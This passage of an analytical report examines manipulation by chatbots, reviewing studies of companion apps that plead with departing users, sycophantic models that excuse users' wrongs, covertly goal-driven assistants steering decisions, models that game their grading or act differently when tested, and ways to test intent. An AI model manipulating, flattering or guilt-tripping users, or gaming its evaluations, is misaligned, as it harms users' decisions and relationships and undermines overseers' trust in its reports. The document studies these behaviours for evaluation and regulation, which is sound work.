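All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, which is correct, but the baseline was an average of only a quarter of a message. The best tactic kept people less than a minute and a half longer. Some of that extra time is ordinary politeness, because people who are told there is one more thing will usually wait to hear it.

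The participants' feelings differed somewhat from what the example of Ruth would suggest. Guilt didn't explain why participants stayed, though De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it may need a longer acquaintance than 15 minutes. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five tactics. Among 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but many were polite.

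Curiosity can also be misplaced, if there is nothing worth hearing. The experimenters had written the "one more thing" line in advance, so the chatbot presumably had nothing particular to add. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It made people more curious than a neutral goodbye did, but it didn't increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing. This is good evidence that people can stay without getting anything they value from it.

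As the last column of the table shows, people resented the arm-grabbing and the neediness, but the most effective tactic put them off no more than a neutral goodbye did. Users' complaints may therefore do little to restrain companies from using it.

These findings don't show that a company planned the replies. The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so longer conversations can bring in more money, and De Freitas and colleagues hypothesised that the firms might build in such tactics. But they leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, a developer's instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning, and whether the designers know about them. Character.ai also advertises millions of characters created by users, so a user may have written the character that sends a clingy reply. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics, but it differs from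 the other apps in both its purpose and its business, so the comparison can't establish which difference is responsible.

Buttons and menus are better evidence of a deliberate choice than a chatbot's sentences, because a person has to design them. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviews earlier research on manipulative design and identifies 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. One example is a ChatGPT message suggesting a break after a long session. The button to keep chatting is large and black, while the option to leave is a line of small text reading "This was helpful". Another example is Replika's reward for logging in every day of the week. A model's imitation of human writing can't explain these features, though a designer may have emphasised the black button out of habit.

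Joshi and colleagues define the patterns from the user's point of view, so they deliberately include ones that nobody intended. They argue that differences between platforms point to design choices even when a model produces the words. This is reasonable, but a design choice can lead to a plea of loneliness even if nobody made it for that purpose. Their review also doesn't measure how common the patterns are. They report no evidence that companies use one of the most worrying patterns, in which a chatbot picks the moment when a user is most vulnerable.

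### Attachment over four weeks

A chatbot can delay a user's departure by a minute without making the user attached to it. In an interview in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas compares attachment to a good friend with attachment to someone needy who demands constant presence. People return again and again to both. Researchers can't tell the two apart by counting visits, so they have to ask about the rest of a person's life.

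*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use. A related paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the signs of problematic use as preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and using ChatGPT to change one's mood.

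On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Since everyone in the study used a chatbot, the season could explain both changes. Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on it, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But they chose how long to chat, so a bad month might have caused both the longer use and the loneliness.

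For the same amount of daily use, participants randomly assigned to the engaging voice were less dependent than those assigned to text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warmth bred dependence. People assigned to discuss personal topics were also less dependent than those who chose their own. Both differences are small. The voice comparison may also be distorted because it adjusts for daily use, which the voice itself affected (people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text). Participants averaged only about five minutes a day overall, and most had never used a companion app. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that an expressive manner is harmful in itself, and little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion.

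The researchers wrote the instructions that made the voice engaging, so that effect was deliberate, while any dependence was something they were watching for. The study is more informative about what OpenAI knew. Four of its authors worked there, and the paper is dated 25 March 2025, a month before OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update without including research on emotional reliance in its launch process. The correlation doesn't prove harm, but after the study it would be hard for OpenAI to say it had never thought of the risk.

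### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot's needy reply to a goodbye pressures the user to feel guilty without good reason. Flattering advice can also relieve guilt that is warranted. Suppose Ruth forgets her sister's birthday, quarrels with her about it and asks a chatbot who was in the wrong. If it tells her that she has been under a lot of pressure and has nothing to apologise for, she will feel better, but she still won't have called her sister to apologise.

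*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven then-current models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an answer that either sided with them or didn't. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

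On seven-point scales, people who got the approving answers rated themselves more in the right, by about two points in the imagined disputes and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet they rated the approving answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with a total of 2,405 people and again find that a single conversation makes people less willing to take responsibility.

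The live experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving one, which could have persuaded people to make apologies they didn't owe. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so it isn't certain that the participants who received approval had the less fitting attitude. That conclusion is better supported for the imagined disputes, where other people had agreed on who was at fault.

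Two findings bear on whether the influence was manipulative. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the answer sounded like a close friend or a machine. This made no difference to how far in the right people felt, so the effect came from the approval rather than a friendly tone. Participants also described the approving model as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. They could see that it agreed with them, but apparently didn't realize that it would have agreed whatever they told it. Knowing this would change how a person treats the model's advice.

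The experiments establish a training incentive to take the user's side. They do not show what commercial developers intend, because the researchers themselves told the model which side to take.

### Warmth that people ask for

Many users would find this suspicion of warmth from AI systems insulting. They ask for warmth and like it, and some have little of it elsewhere. De Freitas found in earlier work that companion apps make people less lonely, largely because they feel heard. A widower who knows he is talking to a program and likes it to say good night to him doesn't obviously need protection.

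The objection is right about the widower, but a company can't show that the same is true of all its users from how long they stay or how highly they rate a reply. In the farewell experiments, people stayed without enjoying it, and in the advice experiments, they preferred answers without realising how one-sided those answers were. A better test is what the person would endorse on reflection, as in Tarsney's account of manipulation. If Ruth reread the conversation about her sister the next morning, knowing that the chatbot takes everybody's side, she would probably wish it had been franker. The widower might say, after rereading his good nights, that he wants them to continue.

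Consent also affects whether an emotional influence counts as manipulation. People who buy tickets for a horror film have agreed to be frightened by something that isn't there, and few people would say the director manipulated them. Joshi and colleagues recommend that chatbots simulate emotions or play roles only for users who have chosen this. But people can't agree to an effect without some idea of what it is. Someone who picks a warm style hasn't agreed to more factual errors, although training for warmth can cause them.

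Knowing that the feelings are simulated may not prevent attachment either. Karpas gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if neglected. Children and adults knew it wasn't alive but looked after it anyway. Some American laws now require reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but most people already know this.

Users must also be able to withdraw consent, so farewells matter for more than the minute a user might lose. When Ruth says good night to her gothic count, she is ending the game as well as the conversation. He can sigh and let her go while still playing the part she asked for. But if he pleads until she stays, he is interfering with her decision to withdraw consent, and her request for a count doesn't permit that. A user who had asked for this pressure, like the one with the tax return, would be an exception, but even she would need a way to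 say that she really meant to leave.

Judging a chatbot by considered preferences or consent assumes that a person already has preferences, which the chatbot satisfies or frustrates. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They argue that in a long relationship with an AI system, a person's preferences develop partly through the relationship. A system could therefore earn good ratings from its users by changing what they want. They define social reward hacking as the use of social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as more engagement, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

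The test of considered preferences is hard to apply when an AI system has changed the preferences themselves. If Ruth has spent a year with an AI companion that made her impatient with her friends, she may sincerely endorse it however long she reflects. One could ask her before she starts using it and again after a month without it, and trust her answers more if they agree. But human friendships also change people's preferences, often for the better, and someone who learned to love opera from a friend would have been poor at predicting it beforehand.

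Kirk and colleagues look beyond preferences to basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others. This gives a reason to prefer a friend who introduces you to opera over a companion who makes you less interested in your friends. But someone has to judge how well a relationship meets a person's needs, and that judgment may contradict the person's own. The needs can also conflict. An AI companion may meet some of a widower's need for connection tonight while making him a little less likely to call his daughter. Whether this leaves him worse off depends partly on whether she would have answered.

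## How to tell the cases apart in a deployed system

Researchers could test whether AI companions lead widowers to call their daughters less often by randomly assigning companions to some widowers and counting the calls in both groups. But the experiment would not show why a companion behaves as it does, or whether its maker knew about the effect on calls. Answering those questions would require other kinds of evidence, much of which only the company holds.

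### Evidence about users

To measure what praise does to people like Ruth, researchers could recruit people with doubtful business plans and randomly assign them to a chatbot that praises every plan or one that checks the arithmetic. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups afterwards must be due to the chatbots. Detecting effects on big decisions takes many people. If 5% of those who got frank advice and 8% of those who got praise gave notice at work within a month, the trial would need slightly more than 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference.

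Few ethics committees would approve a trial that would cost some people their jobs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses small stakes, such as a bonus of a few dollars, to stand in for serious harm. Its results don't show whether people who give up two dollars on a chatbot's advice would also give up a salary.

Researchers also have to decide which changes in people are bad. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance, for example, how much time they would like to spend on a site next month. If they spend twice that, they have missed their own target, and nobody else has to judge how they should live. This doesn't work for every wish, since some people want things that a company ought not to provide.

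Outside researchers can run trials with chatbots they set up themselves, but only a company can randomly assign its own customers to different versions of its chatbot. Companies routinely do this to test products, though a test of whether people like a new version can't detect whether it misleads them. Even a perfect trial would not distinguish the four versions of Ruth's case.

### Evidence about the system

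The easiest way to investigate a reply is to rerun the conversation. If researchers run Ruth's conversation 100 times, the chatbot in version A will praise her plan once or twice, and the others will praise it nearly every time. Rarer faults take more runs to find. If a chatbot praises a hopeless plan once in 1,000 times, researchers have about a 90% chance of missing the fault in 100 runs and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

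Anyone with an account can do this, but not under quite the same conditions, because the company may have changed the model or its system prompt since Ruth's conversation, and a stranger's account lacks whatever the chatbot remembered about her. Repeated sampling also can't distinguish habit, means and policy, since all three produce praise consistently.

Testers can distinguish praise given out of habit from praise meant to influence the user by changing what the system would gain from the praise. A system that intends an effect adapts when that effect is already certain or no longer useful to it. Outsiders can try this by altering the prompt. Developers can run a more convincing test by changing the actual reward and letting the system learn from it, but this also changes the system.

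Retraining tests whether the ratings produced the praise. The developer trains a second copy of the chatbot on ratings from people who had to check the arithmetic before rating. If this copy flatters much less, the original ratings were at least part of the cause, which is what the explanatory condition concerns. The developer needs several copies of each kind, since training involves chance. But the comparison doesn't show whether the finished chatbot has an aim, because different ratings would have changed the chatbots in both version B and version C. Outsiders can retrain only models whose makers have released them, and a commercial chatbot with a secret training recipe may behave differently from these models.

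If researchers with access to a model's internal activity lowered the rating it predicted for praise and the praise stopped, that would be strong evidence for version C. Finding activity that accompanies praise is much weaker evidence, since that activity might track a cheerful tone. Finding no sign of a predicted rating is even weaker evidence against version C, because the model may represent ratings in a way that nobody thought to look for.

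The main obstacle to telling these cases apart is lack of access. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outsiders study deployed systems, since the results could embarrass the company. Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm but withheld the trained models' weights, which an auditor looking for manipulation would need most.

### Evidence about the developer

A chatbot's flattery looks the same whether its maker ordered it or overlooked it, so only evidence about the company can establish version D. Design documents record what the company asked for, including the reward signals, the instructions to raters and the system prompt. Product-test records show what the company measured and why it kept one version rather than another. If a launch memo says the company chose the warmer of two chatbots because it led to more renewals, the company selected for renewals.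 If the memo also says that the warmer one praises bad plans, the company knew that flattery was helping it get them. Dated complaints and the company's responses to them show when it knew of the problem at the latest and what it did next.

Such records can mislead in both directions. People leave awkward reasons out of memos, and an engineer's excited message about renewals may have had no influence on the decision. A company's order to make its chatbot flatter users may also have no effect, while the chatbot flatters them for another reason, such as imitation of human writing. To show that a policy caused the flattery, investigators would have to compare the chatbot before and after the company carried out the policy.

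Employees can see these records, and courts and regulators can often demand them, but the public sees only what the company publishes or somebody leaks. Some evidence may no longer exist. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, cited by Carroll and colleagues, warns that firms that tailor their marketing to each person create too many versions to monitor and may be unable to recover them later. A chatbot that writes a new reply every time creates the same problem unless the company keeps logs. Willis also notes that American courts still treat proof of intent as important evidence of deceptive trading, although most of the relevant laws don't require it.

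### A test of whether a chatbot wants you to stay

De Freitas and colleagues found that some companion apps discourage people from leaving. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether one chatbot does this to prolong conversations. She writes 400 different conversations that end with the user saying goodbye, and randomly divides them into two groups of 200. For one group, she tells the chatbot in the system prompt that the company scores it on session length, and for the other, that session length doesn't count. Readers who don't know which prompt the chatbot received then mark every reply that discourages the user from leaving.

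They find 60 such replies when session length counts and 16 when it doesn't, or 30% and 8%. The difference is 22 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move the result, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 15 to 29 points. If the prompts really made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million experiments.

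The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose the experimenter had instead written 20 conversations, used ten with each prompt and run each one 20 times. Replies to the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so 20 runs of one conversation provide less information than one run each of 20 different conversations. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between such replies, the interval would widen to 6–38 points. She would still have good evidence of a difference, but her estimate of its size would be much less precise.

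The groups differed systematically only in the sentence about scoring, so that sentence must have caused the extra pleas. This suggests that the chatbot is sensitive to the goal, since a fixed habit of pleading with users would have appeared about equally often in both groups.

However, the chatbot may have read the sentence about scoring as an instruction to keep people talking, and followed it. Companies don't usually mention what they score unless they want more of it. Similarly, a waiter whose manager mentions that head office counts desserts will start recommending them, even if he doesn't care how many anyone eats.

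This would not rule out system intent. If the chatbot pleads because it predicts that pleading will keep the user there, it has chosen the plea for its effect, no matter who suggested the goal. But most users would want to know whether the chatbot pursues longer sessions when nobody mentions them, and the experiment would give no reason to think it does.

The experimenter can separate some of these explanations with further prompts. One could state that the company scores session length but has already recorded the final score for this session. If the pleas fall to around 8%, they depended on what the chatbot could still gain. If they stay near 30%, the mention of session length probably just triggered a clingy style of writing. Another prompt could state that the company scores session length but wants users to leave whenever they like. If the chatbot still pleads, following the company's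 wishes does not fully explain its behavior.

Suppose the chatbot had discouraged users from leaving in 60 of 200 conversations under each prompt. The confidence interval for the difference would run from −9 to +9 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even if the prompts made no difference at all, that would not show that the chatbot's behavior was acceptable, because it would still be pleading with three users in ten. Training that rewarded long sessions might have made pleading a habit, and telling the chatbot in a prompt that pleading is no longer rewarded would not by itself remove the habit. A null result is therefore evidence against version C but is what we would expect under version B. The 16 pleas in the original experiment might also have come from such a habit.

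### What current evaluations measure

Researchers have measured manipulation by AI systems in several ways, and their headline numbers are easy to misread. It helps to check whether each number measures the effect on people, the system's intent, or its propensity, meaning how often it manipulates people unprompted.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how AI assistants affected people's decisions in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on GPT-4o, and to decisions about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each invented situation had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

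The neutral assistant had instructions to help. The manipulative assistant had instructions to covertly steer people towards a particular harmful option. It would earn 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Assistant | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the best option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to the best option |
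|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful moves on purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The effect is large in both sets. About 87% of the people who used the manipulative assistant without the list still found it helpful.

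In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, giving a manipulative assistant a list of tactics made little difference to people's choices. The researchers conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people, and worry about assistants that nobody explicitly designed to manipulate. But both manipulative assistants were instructed to influence people covertly, so the trial doesn't show how often GPT-4o would do so without such instructions. The trial also doesn't test intent, despite its points system, because the researchers didn't compare assistants that had the same instructions but different points. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants didn't have to pay for what they chose.

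Google DeepMind's study, by Akbulut and colleagues, measured both effect and something close to propensity. In it, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. For half of these people, the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For the rest, it was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

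Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they didn't. Giving a model a goal can therefore lead it to manipulate people even when nobody asked it to. But an ordinary assistant has no covert goal of winning people over to a policy, so 8.8% doesn't measure how often it would use these tactics in everyday conversations.

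More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On policy, talking with the model strengthened or reversed people's views more often than the cards did, but the effects of the two sets of instructions did not differ significantly. On supplements, the model without the manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while disparaging other groups correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have used guilt with people who were already resisting.

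Developers can't infer how many minds a system's guilt trips change by counting the guilt trips. They can't infer manipulation from the number of changed minds either, since a conversation can also change someone's mind by giving good reasons. Results from one country may not hold in another. People in India differed significantly from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

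*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested only what models write, with no human users. It gave 14 models, now well out of date, 660 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Three of the same models judged all the replies, including their own. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour the prompt was meant to provoke, and rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. By type of behaviour, the rate was 77% for attempts to build a friendship that might keep the user coming back and 13% for sycophancy.

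These rates measure how models respond to prompts meant to provoke them, and most real use doesn't involve such prompts. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful material, need not involve manipulating the user. The researchers also took only one reply to each prompt, with the randomness set to zero. This setting produces roughly the model's most likely reply, so the test would miss an unlucky draw like the one in version A.

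Kran and colleagues also claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products. Their evidence is that the models often favoured those products in their replies, in 64% of the relevant cases for GPT-4. A company might have arranged this deliberately, or its model might have learned the preference from press releases, reviews, or sample conversations in which it introduces itself by name. To tell which happened, one would need to see the training data and the instructions to raters rather than more replies.

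In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, their term for when a person ends up with false beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that don't reflect her own values. In 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, they found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. This potential usually came from Claude agreeing with users rather than inventing falsehoods.

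A conversation can have the potential to distort a user's beliefs without actually doing so. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, which they think is probably an underestimate. For example, a classifier might detect that the chatbot had validated Ruth's questionable plan, but it couldn't detect that she resigned a week later unless she came back and mentioned it. It also couldn't determine what she would have done without the praise, because the study had no comparison group.

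Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. People who seemed to have acted against their own values gave lower ratings, often because they regretted a message Claude had written for them. A developer that trained on these ratings would reward harm that users don't notice.

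They then tested whether Anthropic's own training rewards disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, collected 32 replies to each, and used a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like, to pick the best. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, they should become more common among its picks as it chose from more candidates, but their share hardly changed. So on these prompts, this preference model gave Claude little incentive either to disempower people or to stop doing so. This is evidence about what training rewards, but it doesn't show why the finished Claude gives a particular reply.

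System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly report measures of propensity. Anthropic's automated audit, Petri 2.0, scores sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions from 1 to 10, where lower is better. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), each score combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is. A middling score could therefore reflect constant mild flattery or occasional encouragement of a dangerous delusion, which call for different responses.

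The cards also compare new models with old ones on users' well-being. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports results similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the models had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on Claude's website largely dealt with such problems. An operator's product built on the same model may not have that prompt, so tests of the website may not show how the product behaves.

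OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring intent, with a section on what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. The chatbot in version C might reason this way before praising Ruth, but it could also praise her without writing any such reasoning. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is one reason OpenAI cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

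### If only harm matters

A regulator might reply that there is no need to tell the cases apart. People lose jobs, money and friends because of what chatbots tell them, and they lose just as much whether the influence was unintended or deliberate. When a restaurant poisons its customers, the inspector closes the kitchen without first asking whether the cook meant to do it. On this view, regulators should measure the harm, penalise companies for it and leave them to work out the causes.

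For some purposes the cause doesn't matter. A company that finds its chatbot encouraging delusions should withdraw it at once and investigate afterwards, and Ruth needs money for her rent whatever the chatbot's reasons were. But the company needs to know the cause before it puts the chatbot back into use, because a fix aimed at the wrong cause won't solve the problem.

The same is true of a chatbot that discourages people from leaving. If this is a habit, the developer can probably fix it by training on better farewells. If the chatbot is trying to prolong conversations, that training may only teach it another method, such as saving the most useful part of an answer until the user says goodbye. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered lies out of a booking assistant's training data, the assistant steered people away from booking instead. The chatbot's developer would have to stop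 rewarding long sessions, then look for new tactics as well as old ones. Carroll and colleagues also point out that incentives would matter even if manipulation were defined only by its impact on people, because changing incentives can prevent a system from learning to manipulate anyone.

Past harm is also a poor guide to what a system will do in a new setting. Suppose two companion chatbots plead with users equally often and have the same record of harm, but one pleads from habit and the other to prolong the session. A bank then installs both on its helpline and scores them on how quickly they finish each conversation. The first will keep asking people to stay, which will irritate them. The second will stop pleading and may hurry a customer off the line before he has finished reporting a fraud.

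Telling the cases apart also matters for assigning blame. Suppose two companies' chatbots each talk 500 people into hopeless businesses. One company tested carefully and missed the flaw, while the other found it and kept it because it brought in renewals. A regulator who considered only harm would fine them equally. If the fine were smaller than the income from renewals, the second company would have no financial reason to change. The first had nothing to gain from the flaw and would presumably have fixed it anyway. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof of fault, may still be a sensible way to compensate victims. But a penalty meant to deter exploitation has to take away what the company gained from it, so someone must first find out whether the company was exploiting its users.

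The table lists what investigators would look for in Ruth's case and what they could do about it. A real chatbot may fit more than one row, for instance if a company discovers a habit in its chatbot and decides to keep it.

| Version | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A: luck | In thousands of repeated runs, the chatbot nearly always mentions the postage. The rare praise is no more common when praise would earn more. | Reduce the randomness of replies, and have a second system check advice on major decisions. |
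| B: habit | The chatbot praises good and bad plans alike, even when praise earns nothing. Copies trained on ratings from people who checked the arithmetic do so much less. | Correct the ratings or sample conversations, retrain, and test again with users who have bad plans. |
| C: means | Praise falls when a good rating is already certain or when the user prefers bluntness. Changing the model's internal estimate of the rating changes its reply. | Stop rewarding ratings gained by changing the user's opinion. Test for substitute tactics in unfamiliar settings before wider release. |
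| D: policy | Design documents or product-test records show that the company chose praise, or kept it, because it brings renewals. | Order the company to stop, take away what it gained, and have outsiders check later versions. |
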